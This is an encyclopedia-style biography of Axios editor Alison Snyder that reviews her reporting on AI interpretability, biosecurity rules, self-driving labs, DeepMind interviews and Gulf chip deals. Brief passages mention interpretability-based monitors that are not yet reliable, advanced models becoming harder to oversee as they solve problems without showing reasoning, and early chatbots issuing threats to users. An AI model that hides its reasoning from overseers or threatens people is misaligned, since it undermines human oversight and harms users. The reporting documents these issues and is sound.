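# Alison Snyder: science journalist and Axios managing editor

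## Education, earlier jobs and posts at Axios

Alison Snyder is a science journalist and editor. From May 2017 to September 2024 she wrote Axios Science, a weekly newsletter from the US news company Axios, and she also became one of the company's managing editors. The newsletter covered science in general, but AI became a regular subject. Of the last five editions listed on her Axios author page, *Alison Snyder*, two have AI in their titles, one is about insect-borne illness, one is about DNA data and one is a farewell. The two latest articles on the page, from May 2025, are about the Trump administration's AI deals with Gulf states. Snyder came to AI from chemistry and biology, and wrote about it for people who mostly follow politics and business.

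Readers of her later work need some familiarity with generative AI and large language models. Generative AI systems produce text, images or other material from patterns learned in large amounts of data. Large language models are generative AI systems trained on text, largely by predicting the next word. They power chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude.

### Degrees and early writing

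The fullest account of Snyder's education is her biography from Aspen Ideas, a festival of public talks where she has appeared. It lists a bachelor's degree in chemical engineering from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a master's in botany from the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, and a master's in journalism from New York University, but gives no years.

Her student journalism helps to date the last of these degrees. Students in New York University's Science, Health and Environmental Reporting Program run an online magazine, Scienceline. It lists an Alison Snyder among the thirteen members of the program's 24th class, and its archive of her work, *Alison Snyder*, has four pieces from July to November 2006. Her name, university and profession match those of the Axios editor. This isn't proof, but it's unlikely that such a small program produced two science journalists called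 Alison Snyder.

The four pieces cover subjects other than AI. Snyder's July 2006 feature was about farmers who raise worms and sell the manure. One of them, Dave Greninger, told her he could not meet demand and was limiting sales because he lacked a big building. Another source expected the market to outgrow small farmers. In August she answered a question from a reader in Detroit, and in November Snyder (2006) reviewed Michael Pollan's book on where American meals come from. She ends the review with her own view that knowing what a meal contains and how it reached the plate "may make us and our environment healthier."

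The remaining piece, Scienceline's *Janna Levin on the ‘Line* (2006), is the closest to Snyder's later subject. It is an interview with Levin, a cosmologist at Barnard College and Columbia University who had just written *A Madman Dreams of Turing Machines*, a novel about the mathematicians Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. Snyder introduced her as a physicist used to the fringes of the field. Levin had argued that the universe might be finite, an idea that other physicists later accepted as possible, and now doubted that one neat equation could describe all physical forces. Most of Snyder's questions were about form and purpose, including why Levin had written an earlier book as letters, whether she felt she was popularizing science, and why it matters that people understand abstract ideas like cosmology.

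Asked why she had chosen Gödel and Turing, Levin said that together they had "essentially proved that there is no mathematical theory of everything." This loosely describes two results from the 1930s. Gödel showed that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, provided a mechanical procedure can list the axioms. Turing showed that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every statement, whether a proof exists. He defined such a procedure using an imaginary machine, which became the standard model of a computer. Levin also said that Turing came to believe people were "no more than biological machines", which is her description of his beliefs. That claim has been close to the centre of arguments about AI ever since. The interview ends with that answer, and Snyder did not ask whether machines could think.

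### The Lancet and The Washington Post

Snyder went on to write for The Daily Beast, Scientific American, The Scientist and The Lancet, according to Aspen Ideas. For The Lancet, a British medical journal, she wrote obituaries of scientists and doctors. *Charles Farthing* (Snyder, 2014) is about a doctor known for treating HIV. *Susan Lindquist* (Snyder, 2016) is about a molecular biologist who studied how proteins fold and how prions, which are misfolded proteins, pass on their shape. The Lindquist obituary appeared in December 2016, five months before Axios Science began.

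An obituary she wrote in 2012 gives a better idea of how she handled a scientific dispute. William Reeves had led research on chronic fatigue syndrome at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for nearly two decades, and many patients had come to dislike him. Snyder (2012), in *William Reeves, former head of CFS programme at Centers for Disease Control*, set out his findings before turning to the quarrel. Reeves and Australian colleagues had followed 253 people with one of three infections, and 28 of them, or 11%, developed the syndrome. He had also published a series of papers that found no association between the syndrome and several other suspected microbes. He then began to study personality and stress early in life, which many patient organisations resented.

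Snyder also reported in the obituary that many of the same patients had championed Reeves a few years earlier, when he blew the whistle on superiors who had spent money meant for chronic fatigue syndrome on other diseases. In 2009 he quickly questioned a *Science* paper, since retracted, that linked the syndrome to a retrovirus called XMRV. According to his colleague Peter White, patient groups then pressed the CDC to remove him from the programme. The agency moved him to other work in 2010.

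Snyder's own description is "a divisive figure among patients and researchers". The praise comes from the three people she quoted, White, the Harvard physician Anthony Komaroff and Elizabeth Unger of the CDC, who are all on one side. She quoted no patients. Obituaries do tend to rely on colleagues, and she did report the patients' anger, but readers learn what the patients objected to only from her summary and from people who thought them mistaken.

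Her last known post before Axios was at The Washington Post. Aspen Ideas describes her as an executive producer there, in charge of the editorial team for Washington Post Live, the newspaper's events business. The Post advertised a more junior job, senior editorial producer, which involved booking speakers, shaping the editorial content of events and video, and reporting to the executive producer. Snyder's job was therefore probably closer to commissioning and running live interviews than to writing articles. She later appeared on stage at Axios events. Her biographies don't include the dates of her time at the Post.

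### The launch of Axios Science

Axios gave Snyder a newsletter only a few months after it began publishing in January 2017. Poynter, a US journalism institute, called it a new startup from Jim VandeHei, a founder of the political news site Politico. Axios publishes short news items on its site and in newsletters. Its house style, called Smart Brevity, uses bulleted items under fixed labels such as "Why it matters" and "Yes, but". Readers can get the main point from the first labeled item. The drawback for a science writer is that methods and caveats have to fit into a line or two.

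Axios (2017) announced the science newsletter in the same style, with one paragraph under "Why it matters" and another under "Sound smart". The newsletter would start on 18 May 2017, alongside a science section on the website. Axios introduced Snyder as a "scientist turned journalist". Besides writing the weekly newsletter, she would lead the team, which was to do original reporting and analysis and pick out the best science stories from elsewhere.

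Axios listed medicine, space, neuroscience and physics among the subjects it would cover. It promised interviews with scientists, including the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, and a series of commentary by researchers, doctors and policy experts. The series had already covered the search for alien life, genetic testing for cancer, and brain-machine interfaces. The launch sponsor was Elysium Health, which sells dietary supplements.

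The list did not include AI. Axios came closest with brain-machine interfaces and with VandeHei's remark that readers wanted to know how scientific advances "intersect with technology, business, politics, and other key areas". The omission doesn't mean much, because the list named four fields and added "and more", and Axios already covered technology elsewhere, where an editor in 2017 might well have put AI. ChatGPT came out five and a half years later. The announcement does show that Axios did not hire Snyder as an AI reporter or use AI as a selling point for her newsletter.

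VandeHei's remark helps explain how the science newsletter could come to include AI. He had pitched Axios's media coverage to Poynter in similar terms, as a way to help "political and business leaders" and other serious readers understand a fast-changing field. It made sense for a science newsletter with that aim to follow research from the laboratory into companies and governments.

### Managing editor

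Axios has several managing editors at once, each overseeing a group of subjects or a function, though in most newsrooms the title belongs to one person, the second in command. Eileen Drage O'Reilly is managing editor of standards and training and oversees the staff who teach Smart Brevity, according to her Axios author page, *Eileen Drage O'Reilly* (2026). Snyder wrote almost every issue of Axios Science, but O'Reilly wrote one in August 2022. Ben Berkowitz was managing editor of business and markets, in charge of five newsletters, until he was promoted to head of news, according to Roush's *Axios names Berkowitz head of news* (2025).

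Snyder's biographies describe her area at Axios differently. Aspen Ideas says she oversees "science, space, and transportation, among other topics". SOSV, a venture capital firm that listed her as a speaker at a climate technology event, names science, health and world coverage. Her Axios author page names science, space and world news.

These biographies probably date from different years. The Aspen Ideas one is undated, but it appears above a session on mental health "during the pandemic", which suggests 2020 or soon after. SOSV's has a 2025 copyright line, though website footers often update automatically. The Axios version still describes her as the author of the weekly newsletter, so it probably dates from before September 2024. The SOSV version best fits her last listed articles, which were two in April 2025 on the government's move against food dyes and three in May on President Trump's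 trip to the Gulf. So her duties seem to have lost transportation and gained world news at some point, but the order of the two later versions is a guess.

Science is the only subject that appears in all three biographies, and none of them mentions AI or technology. Axios covers those in a separate newsletter, Axios AI+, and holds live events called AI+ Summits. In August 2026 it hired Bradley Olson from The Wall Street Journal as managing editor for AI and technology (Roush, 2026, *Axios hires Olson as ME for AI and technology coverage*). Snyder would have written or edited any AI stories from the science desk, or later from world news, and the biographies give no reason to credit her with the company's AI coverage as a whole.

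It is unclear whether she still works at Axios. In June 2026 the company's website still listed her as a managing editor, but the biography's line about the newsletter was out of date, so the title may be too. The latest story under her name was from 18 May 2025. A gap of a year is less unusual for an editor than for a reporter, because an editor may spend months on other people's articles without a byline.

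Snyder's current post is unconfirmed. AAE Speakers Bureau's *Alison Snyder*, updated in 2026, lists her as a managing editor at Axios, but its text matches the Aspen Ideas biography word for word and could easily be years old. me.sh's *Alison Snyder*, an unsourced online profile, has "Managing editor, Axios" at the top and "former Managing Editor" a few lines below. No announcement of a departure or a new job has turned up. The last firm evidence of her working for Axios is the May 2025 article.

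## How Axios Science covered AI research and its risks

Snyder's earliest known AI item ran in Axios Science on 1 June 2017, two weeks after its launch. She had led the first two editions, on 18 and 25 May, with geoengineering and pandemics, and neither had an AI item. In the June item, she asked whether computers could be creative and described an annual contest at Dartmouth College for programs that write sonnets or finish short stories. The previous year's story programs had fooled one judge, once. Six researchers and company heads gave her short answers. Ed Newton-Rex, who ran the company Jukedeck, thought computers were already creative, while the composer Oded Ben-Tal expected the definition of creativity to change.

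In the same edition, Snyder told readers that Axios was starting a newsletter by Steve LeVine on robots, AI, jobs and economics, so Axios had a second newsletter covering AI almost from the start. Her next edition of Axios Science, on 8 June 2017, mentioned AI only in a one-line link to a story about Woebot, a therapy chatbot.

### AI items from late 2017 to 2019

Snyder opened the 14 December 2017 edition of Axios Science with news that a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, had found two planets in data from NASA's Kepler telescope. The network learned from 15,000 signals that scientists had labeled, then searched data from 670 stars. Her second item was about a program that detected the spread of a type of breast cancer as well as or better than pathologists. She followed it with a warning from Elad Walach, head of the medical AI company Aidoc, who thought there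 was too little research so far and that medical AI was "not just plug and play."

Snyder produced some of her AI work from this period with colleagues. She contributed reporting to Axios' *The biggest AI stories of 2017*, a survey of researchers in which Been Kim of Google Brain welcomed the "overwhelming interest" in interpretability, the study of how AI models reach their answers. In January 2018, Snyder, O'Reilly and Ross chose seven science stories to follow that year for Axios' *What to watch in science this year* (2018). Fourth on their list was "the embodiment of AI", meaning more capable AI in robots.

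The most ambitious early item is the lead of Axios Science of 8 August 2019, which Snyder wrote with her colleague Kaveh Waddell. It covers the credit-assignment problem, which is how a brain or a neural network determines which of its parts to change to do a task better. Neural networks mostly use backpropagation. The network makes a prediction, a program measures how far it was from the right answer, and information about the error passes back through the layers to adjust the connections. Some neuroscientists suspected that brains do something similar. To test this, researchers in Toronto and at the AI lab DeepMind showed mice the same moving shapes for hours and then made one shape move the wrong way. Their preliminary results suggested that a particular signal passes between neurons only when the animal sees such an error.

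Snyder and Waddell gave skeptics considerable space. The psychologist Gary Marcus told them that the models were far too simple for an organ as complex as the brain, and the neuroscientist Aaron Batista doubted that the brain literally runs backpropagation.

Snyder's editions from 2018 and from 2020 to 2022 have not turned up, so these examples can't show whether her AI coverage grew steadily or jumped after ChatGPT came out. In the last edition, she credited Andrew Freedman, an Axios colleague, with also writing the newsletter for more than a year, but she didn't give dates.

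### Generative AI in 2023 and 2024

At least seven editions between March 2023 and August 2024 led with AI, under the heading "1 big thing". The newsletter was weekly, so this count gives little indication of AI's overall share of its coverage. The first of the seven, Snyder's *New AI territory* (2023), opened with an interview with DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis.

Three weeks later Snyder wrote about how chatbots might affect their users. Axios' *How AI might change our judgment and decision-making* (2023) shows that psychologists had more questions than results at that point. Gaurav Suri of San Francisco State University pointed her to experiments from the 1930s in which people in a dark room estimated how far a light had moved. The light was stationary, but people in groups shifted their estimates toward everyone else's. Suri wanted to know whether a chatbot would influence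 people in the same way.

One sentence in Snyder's *An algorithm's advice* (2023) changed after she sent it out in her newsletter. In the emailed version, which a blog reposted, she wrote that people making specific predictions "prefer algorithmic advice to human advice". Her source was Jennifer Logg of Georgetown University, who cited an unpublished working paper. On the Axios site, the sentence reads that they "use algorithmic advice more than human advice", and Logg also cites a 2019 study. "Use" is the better verb, because Snyder had just reported that most people, when asked, say they prefer a human's judgment. An editor's note explains the added study but not the change of verb.

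In Axios Science on 17 November 2023, Snyder wrote about models that learn from DNA and protein sequences much as language models learn from text. Researchers hoped to use them to design new molecules. DNA is difficult to model because it has no obvious words to split it into, distant stretches of it affect one another, and reading from a different starting point can give a different protein. Kyunghyun Cho, who works at New York University and the biotechnology company Genentech, told her that language models speed up what people already know how to do. In biology, he said, nobody knows the answer beforehand, so "the burden of validation is ... enormous." Unlike a chatbot's text, which anyone can judge by reading it, a new protein has to be tested in a laboratory.

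The 7 December 2023 edition of Axios Science led with smaller AI models. Developers can make one by distillation, in which a small "student" model is trained to imitate a large "teacher". Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University said his team's model had outperformed a GPT model 700 times its size on three language tasks. Sara Hooker, who led the nonprofit research lab of the AI company Cohere, replied that student models still did worse on many rarer tasks.

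Axios' *A year of discovery*, a review of science in 2023 that Snyder may or may not have written, put AI-assisted discovery at the top. Its examples were a famous math problem, a new class of antibiotics, and the predicted structures of nearly 400,000 possible materials. The materials are the weakest of these discoveries, since a predicted structure is only a candidate until someone makes the material.

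Axios had covered AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, for years. Its article *AI accelerates solving some of biology's longtime cellular mysteries* (2021) reported that, according to scientists, AlphaFold2 gave a "good prediction" about 95% of the time. Snyder's lead in Axios Science of 9 May 2024 was about AlphaFold 3, which also predicts how proteins interact with DNA, RNA and other molecules. That is a harder problem, and the reported accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% depending on the type of interaction. John Jumper of DeepMind told Axios that "we wouldn't consider them solved."

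AlphaFold 3 uses diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. It starts with a cloud of atoms and refines it step by step into a structure. Snyder explained that in the flexible parts of a protein, which have no single shape, diffusion can produce plausible-looking structures that could not exist. She compared these structures to chatbots' hallucinations and added that the program marks them as low-confidence. DeepMind also restricted what researchers could model on its server, particularly potential drugs, and some scientists told Axios that this could limit the tool's impact.

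### Inside the "black box"

In her first edition, Snyder wrote that scientists need to measure uncertainty and "journalists need to responsibly convey it". She slightly misstated her own example, giving the odds that the discovery of the Higgs boson was a fluke as 1 in 3.5 million. That figure is the chance of seeing such a strong signal if the particle did not exist. Her standard is still useful for judging her AI items, such as the lead of Axios Science on 22 August 2024.

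Snyder reported on interpretability. Researchers often call language models black boxes because developers don't write the rules by which a model picks its words, and people can't understand a trained model by reading the numbers inside it. Marissa Connor of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute told Snyder that knowing only a model's inputs and outputs was not enough. If a model helps diagnose patients, Connor said, people need to know why it gave a particular answer.

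Snyder described the method in one sentence: researchers look at which combinations of artificial neurons become active when a user enters something. They call these combinations features, and match them to people, places, objects and ideas. She left out the step in the middle. A single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, so researchers train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activity of a whole layer as a sum of simpler patterns:

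x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the layer's activity, each d is a fixed pattern across its neurons, and each f is how strongly that pattern is present. Training pushes nearly all the f values to zero for any one input, leaving a few patterns to account for it. Researchers then collect the passages that make a given f large. If those passages are all about Albert Einstein, the researchers call that pattern the Einstein feature.

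Anthropic did this for one layer of its Claude Sonnet model. Its researchers found that related features sit close together. For example, "inner conflict" is near features for relationship breakups, conflicting allegiances and the catch-22. When they changed the strength of features by hand, the model's responses changed too. This second result is more important because it is evidence that the model uses the features and that developers might steer it with them.

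Snyder went on to write that OpenAI "found 16 million features" in a layer near the end of GPT-4. "Found" overstates the result, because researchers choose the number of features before they train the autoencoder. The figure therefore measures the size of their tool at least as much as the contents of the model. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope has 30 million features, but that total combines many separate autoencoders covering every layer of a version of the company's Gemma model, so the two numbers don't show which project did better.

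Snyder put her caveat under "Yes, but", directly after the OpenAI result. Researchers at both companies acknowledged in their papers that it was early days, especially for any use in AI safety. They had examined part of each model and captured a fraction of its concepts. The label is useful here because readers who have just learned that features might control a model also need to know how little of it anyone has mapped. Snyder then presented Gemma Scope as an attempt to get past that limit. She didn't mention that DeepMind had gained coverage partly by working with Gemma models, which are much smaller than GPT-4.

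The caveat also comes from the companies themselves. Connor spoke about why the research matters, and the other person quoted, Peter Lee of Microsoft Research, compared the gap between a model's input and output to the gap between DNA and behavior in biology. No outside researcher commented on whether the features explain what the models do.

That doubt turned out to matter in December 2026, when Anthropic's interpretability team shifted its focus from fully explaining neural networks to safety work that could pay off within 18 months. Jack Lindsey wrote in the team's "Interpretability team priorities update" that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Translating internal activity into text was going better, and Anthropic was building monitors based on this work, though the team did not think them reliable enough to be a main line of defense.

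### Self-driving labs

Snyder led the 8 August 2024 issue of Axios Science with a story about laboratories that run experiments by themselves. An AI system proposes a material, robots make and test it, and the system analyzes the result and decides what to try next. Each round adds data, which should improve the system's choices. She presented the labs as an asset that countries want for economic and security reasons.

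Getting a material from discovery to high-volume manufacturing takes 20 years and $100 million on average. Milad Abolhasani of North Carolina State University, who works on self-driving labs, said they could make the process 100 to 1,000 times faster and cut the cost to less than $1 million.

Snyder's item included a report by Abolhasani and colleagues that their lab learned more about certain catalytic reactions in five days than researchers typically do in six months. Taken at face value, that is a speed-up of about 36 times or somewhat more, well short of 100, on a task suited to automation. The 20 years also include the move to mass production, so a faster laboratory would shorten only part of that time. The forecast may still come true, but the evidence she reported supports a smaller speed-up in only part of the process.

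Snyder was brief about the best-known result in the field. In 2023 Google DeepMind and the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, announced that they had found and made over 40 new materials. Snyder noted in parentheses that a team of researchers had questioned this, but the objection deserved more space. Chemists including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop argued that the lab had discovered no new materials. They considered the automated analysis of X-ray data unreliable, and thought many of the products were probably known compounds whose atoms were arranged in a less orderly way than the predictions assumed. If they are right, the system's weak point is how it checks its own work, and a system that learns from its results will also learn from those mistakes.

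Snyder gave more attention to the hardware. Most of the labs were one-off setups doing experiments that are fairly easy to automate. They could not yet make a wide enough variety of molecules, work under harsh conditions or carry out reactions with several steps, which Abolhasani called "real chemistry." They had no standard equipment or software, and far less training data than chatbots. But Charles Yang of the US Department of Energy said working labs would generate their own data. Canada was already spending $200 million on a project led by the University of Toronto, and a US interagency group wanted a similar consortium.

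### Rules for biological AI

The second item on 22 August 2024 covered a proposal in the journal *Science* by Anita Cicero and Tom Inglesby's center at Johns Hopkins, with other experts. They worried that AI models trained on biological data, which could help design vaccines, might also help design more dangerous viruses. They wrote that developers' promises to test their own models were important but "cannot stand alone." They wanted governments to require tests before release for models trained with large computing resources on large amounts of biological data, and for models trained on especially sensitive data. The rules would exempt most academic work but cover privately funded models, since companies do much of the development.

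The group also called for a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to check their customers and orders, since a digital design can't infect anyone until someone turns the sequence into molecules. From October 2024, federally funded researchers would have to buy from suppliers that made these checks, but that requirement didn't apply to the suppliers themselves.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University objected. At an event the day before, she had said that making biological weapons is "very complex, very complicated", and that governments should understand what the models can do before regulating them. Snyder labeled the disagreement "Friction point". Compulsory testing is one way to find out what the models can do, so the dispute is over whether the tests should be a legal condition of release while the danger is still uncertain.

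Snyder also reported research by OpenAI, the think tank RAND and others, who argued that current language models did not increase the risk of a bioweapon. Under "Yes, but," she added that many researchers expected the risk to rise as models improved. She could have added that these studies were about language models, while the *Science* proposal was about models trained on biological data, so the studies don't settle how much a specialized design tool could help an attacker.

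Even for chatbots, the reassurance did not last long. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July. Neither company said it had shown that its model could do this, so Ouagrham-Gormley's question about real capability was still open, but both added safeguards without waiting for proof.

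### The last edition

Axios Science published its final edition on 5 September 2024. Snyder gave no reason in it for the closure. She thanked readers for a week of messages about the newsletter, so they evidently already knew it was ending. She said she would keep writing about science and referred readers to Axios AI+ for news of AI and other technologies.

In most of her AI items, she reported other people's findings and opinions, but she led this one with a list of topics she herself would "continue to watch". AI is the first of nine entries and appears in three others, on countries' scientific ambitions, biology and how science is done. The list includes self-driving labs and the debate over guardrails for AI in biology. She also wrote that science "hasn't included or served everyone", a stronger judgment than she usually made in her own voice.

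Under "AI frontiers" she wrote that AI was advancing, but that there were "massive gaps between today's AI systems and a human-like artificial intelligence", which would take some combination of better algorithms, computing power and theory to fill. In mathematics, at least, the gap has since closed quickly. The LessWrong writer djbinder, in "Quantifying the mathocalypse" (December 2026), counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. Robots have progressed less. When the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid in November 2026, the best succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

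Her second concern in the same entry was how these systems work and how anyone can tell whether to trust them with important decisions. Progress has not resolved this concern. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the most advanced models were becoming harder to oversee, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning.

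## Interviews, public events and reporting on AI policy

### Demis Hassabis, March 2023

Snyder's interview with Demis Hassabis appeared on 2 March 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when rival companies were rushing to release their own chatbots. Hassabis ran DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014. In the emailed edition of Axios Science, Snyder wrote that he "told me" AI developers had to be "brave" and responsible, and to analyze benefits and risks before any release. The website version, *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky*, has "told Axios" instead.

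Hassabis wanted developers to use the scientific method to understand a system before deciding when and how to release it. They could put protections in place "beforehand rather than just fixing them after the fact," he said. Snyder mentioned Sparrow, a chatbot DeepMind was developing that would cite its references. Hassabis planned to release it more widely that year, but DeepMind never did. Google merged the lab with Google Brain in April 2023 and focused on the Gemini models. The interview does not specify how much study is enough or who should judge that. The only check Snyder mentioned at DeepMind was an internal ethics review board.

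Hassabis also doubted that developers should make everything open source, meaning free for anyone to download, use and change. He credited this kind of sharing, which included a version of AlphaFold, with bringing "digital speed" to science, but he said open-sourcing was not "a panacea." Snyder didn't print his reasons. Critics of open source usually argue that a developer can't recall a model once people have copies, and that users can strip out its safeguards. Defenders reply that outsiders can inspect and test an open model, and that openness keeps a few companies from controlling the technology. Snyder noted that the AI community had a strong tradition of openness, which gave OpenAI its name, but she quoted no one who disagreed with Hassabis.

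Hassabis called the chatbots of the day "somewhat toy demonstrations" that were "missing things, really big things, like planning, reasoning, memory." That list has quickly become outdated. By December 2026 the strongest models could plan and finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Many chatbots also store information between conversations, though this memory is narrower than a person's.

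His other forecast, that developers might combine generative AI with different learning techniques, has proved more accurate. Companies made models better at reasoning by adding reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. DeepMind had used the same technique to train AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

Snyder added examples of the consequences of testing too late. Companies had taken down or restricted ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and Meta's Galactica, among others, after the systems gave unreliable information, emotional-seeming replies and even threats. Snapchat had released a chatbot that week with a warning about its "many deficiencies" and an apology in advance. Snyder wrote that the rush to put generative AI into products was "potentially putting safety second to speed."

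Google was part of that rush. It already had similar tools but had held them back, and some people suspected it was protecting its search engine. Hassabis denied that fear was the reason and said "it's about being responsible." But he also said "of course, you have to respond to the current dynamics", which is hard to reconcile with studying every system first, because a company that must respond to its rivals may not have the time. Snyder's article includes both statements but no follow-up question about the conflict.

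Hassabis was blunter two years later, at a summit in Paris. Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025) reports him saying that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe. He also thought rules for AI would work only if most nations agreed to them. There is no evidence that Snyder did this second interview.

### Davos, January 2024

In January 2024 Snyder spent several days at the World Economic Forum, the annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, Switzerland. She interviewed Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, on stage at an event called "AI and the Digital Transformation" (Axios, 2024). Snyder already knew live interviews from her time as a producer at Washington Post Live. Her colleague Ryan Heath wrote up the interview for Axios in *Google DeepMind's Lila Ibrahim*, which includes Ibrahim's answers but not Snyder's questions.

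Ibrahim said AI was giving scientists a "completely different understanding of what's out there". Heath's main example was GNoME, a DeepMind tool that had predicted 2.2 million possible new materials. DeepMind considered nearly 400,000 of them stable, and Axios had cited that figure in its review of 2023. In April 2024 the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the predictions and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful.

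AlphaFold was the stronger example. Ibrahim recalled that in 2018 it "was an idea that wasn't working", and said it now covered 200 million proteins. Snyder's article on Hassabis had given a figure of 350,000 from "last summer", but that was DeepMind's count from July 2021, and the total had passed 200 million by July 2022.

Ibrahim said she was more optimistic about risk than a year earlier because AI developers had rapidly improved their cooperation with each other and with governments. She also expected it to be easier to teach an ethical framework for AI to young users than to older generations. This cooperation is encouraging, but it isn't evidence that the systems had become safer, and Ibrahim was speaking for a company that makes them.

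Snyder devoted nearly all of her 19 January newsletter to AI, and its first item was about trust. She cited a survey by the public relations firm Edelman that asked people whom they trusted to tell the truth about innovations. Scientists and "peers" each scored 74%, company technical experts 66%, chief executives 51% and journalists 47%. People who thought new technologies were being managed badly trusted their peers more than scientists. Snyder's headline was about an "AI trust divide", but these figures are about innovation in general. They show more about whom people would believe about AI than about what they think of it.

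The futurist Amy Webb told Snyder that companies were rushing out AI products partly from fear of being left behind, and that some "don't even have a problem to solve." Snyder then described companies trying to earn trust, including Gecko Robotics, which puts sensors on bridges and power plants and trains algorithms on the data. Axios disclosed in the same sentence that Gecko had sponsored an Axios event in Davos, without saying which one. Readers could therefore discount the long quotation that followed, in which Gecko's founder talked about preventing catastrophic failures. No independent engineer commented on whether the system worked.

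Another example was ClimateGPT, a set of models for questions about climate research. Its developers trained some from scratch on scientific data and adapted others from Meta's Llama 2. They recorded changes to the model on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter, and let users trace the data behind an answer, though a traceable answer can still be wrong. The claim that ClimateGPT matched or beat other Llama 2 models on climate tasks came from its own team. Snyder writes near the end of the item that "the genesis of ChatGPT" was a conversation at Davos in 2022, but she almost certainly meant ClimateGPT, since her source was one of its developers.

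Her second item covered the other side of the divide, emerging markets. An Ipsos survey of 31 countries had found that trust and enthusiasm about AI tended to be higher in these countries, which also have more young people. Zeblon Vilakazi, who heads Wits University in Johannesburg, said that earlier industrial revolutions had required factories, while this one mostly required a device. "Our biggest fear is to be left out," he told her. Paula Ingabire, Rwanda's technology minister, argued on a panel that countries shouldn't wait to close the gap in digital access before taking up AI. The difference between countries may be smaller than the survey suggests, because Ipsos does these surveys online, and in poorer countries its respondents are more urban, educated and well-off than the population.

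### Other events and Axios AI+

The Ibrahim interview is the only event for which both Snyder's role and an AI subject are clear. Aspen Ideas lists her for two sessions, the one on mental health and another on how people have used new technologies throughout history, but doesn't say whether she moderated either. The listings for her sessions at the SOSV climate event and the 2025 SXSW festival in Austin, Texas, don't give a subject. In May 2024 she advertised an Axios AI+ Summit in her newsletter and named the industry group Tech:NYC as its partner, but Axios didn't list her among the speakers.

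Her contributions to the Axios AI+ newsletter are harder to count. Axios created it in July 2023 by renaming Login, its technology newsletter, and Axios (2023) introduced Ina Fried and Ryan Heath as its guides. No edition with Snyder's byline or a named credit has turned up, so the count is zero. Three editions do contain text that matches her work:

- On 9 May 2024 Axios (2024) ran an item on AlphaFold 3 with much the same opening as Snyder's own newsletter that day. It also quotes Hassabis, who told Axios that his dream was "a model of a virtual cell".
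- On 23 August 2024 Axios (2024) led with the interpretability story that she had used the day before, and that had also appeared on the website as Axios' *Shedding light on AI's black box* (2024).
- On 16 May 2025 Axios (2025) led with a shorter version of a story on her author page, about AI deals in the Gulf.

The missing credits may reflect editing habits more than authorship. Outside contributors sometimes got a mention, as when Fried credited a colleague, Sara Fischer, for an item in the edition that announced AI+.

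### The Gulf deals, May 2025

In her farewell edition, Snyder named competition between countries in science and technology as a subject to watch. Eight months later, she reported on one of the most valuable parts of that competition, the trade in advanced AI chips, which companies need to train and run large models.

Her first story, written with Barak Ravid and Marc Caputo and published on 12 May 2025, previewed President Trump's trip to Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Officials told them that Trump wanted to return with $1 trillion in deals and investment pledges, and that AI would be a particular focus (Axios, 2025). Saudi Arabia had already pledged $600 billion over four years and the UAE $1.4 trillion over ten. Those pledges added up to twice the target for the trip, so the target was a poor guide to how much new money to expect.

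*Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (Axios, 16 May 2025), which has no known co-author, covers AI deals in Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Nvidia said it would ship 18,000 chips to Humain, a startup backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, for a 500-megawatt data center. AMD announced a $10 billion partnership with Humain, and Amazon and Humain planned to invest more than $5 billion in an "AI zone". The US and UAE governments announced a one-gigawatt data center in Abu Dhabi, the first part of a planned five-gigawatt cluster. The Trump administration was also reportedly considering letting the UAE have more than a million advanced chips.

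The story doesn't explain the Saudi chip figure well enough. Five hundred megawatts for 18,000 chips would be about 28 kilowatts each, more than ten times what one chip uses, even counting cooling. The 18,000 chips were a first batch, and Nvidia had talked of several hundred thousand over five years.

Many in Washington feared that China would get access to the technology. The US restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and the Biden administration had issued a rule that also limited exports to most other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE. Trump's officials scrapped that rule the week before the trip and had no replacement ready. The Commerce Department said it still had to approve the deals. A House committee introduced a bill, the Chip Security Act, that would require location checks on advanced chips and reports of any chips that companies diverted.

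Location checks could help catch smuggling, but a Chinese company could also rent computing power from a data center in Abu Dhabi without moving a chip. Snyder raised this problem under "Yes, but", writing that it was unclear who would be allowed to use the chips and for what.

A longer-term worry was that subsidies would lead companies to build data centers in the Gulf instead of the US. Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to RAND, expected American companies to remain the largest users of chips in the Middle East. But if the equipment was "thousands of miles away in the desert," he asked, "how much control do you have?" He said foreign subsidies had already drawn flat-screen and solar panel manufacturing abroad. The AI+ version left out this argument and the mention of the Abu Dhabi data center.

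The 16 May story gives less space to the case for the deals. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wanted a "partner ecosystem" with fewer restrictions on chips, and a National Security Council spokesperson said that the US could lead in AI while keeping its best technology from adversaries. The Oman Observer's *Is Trump trading away America's tech future?* includes a better argument from officials, who feared that the UAE would try Chinese chips if the US kept refusing it. The argument's weakness at the time was that Huawei, China's leading chipmaker, had not yet exported any AI chips.

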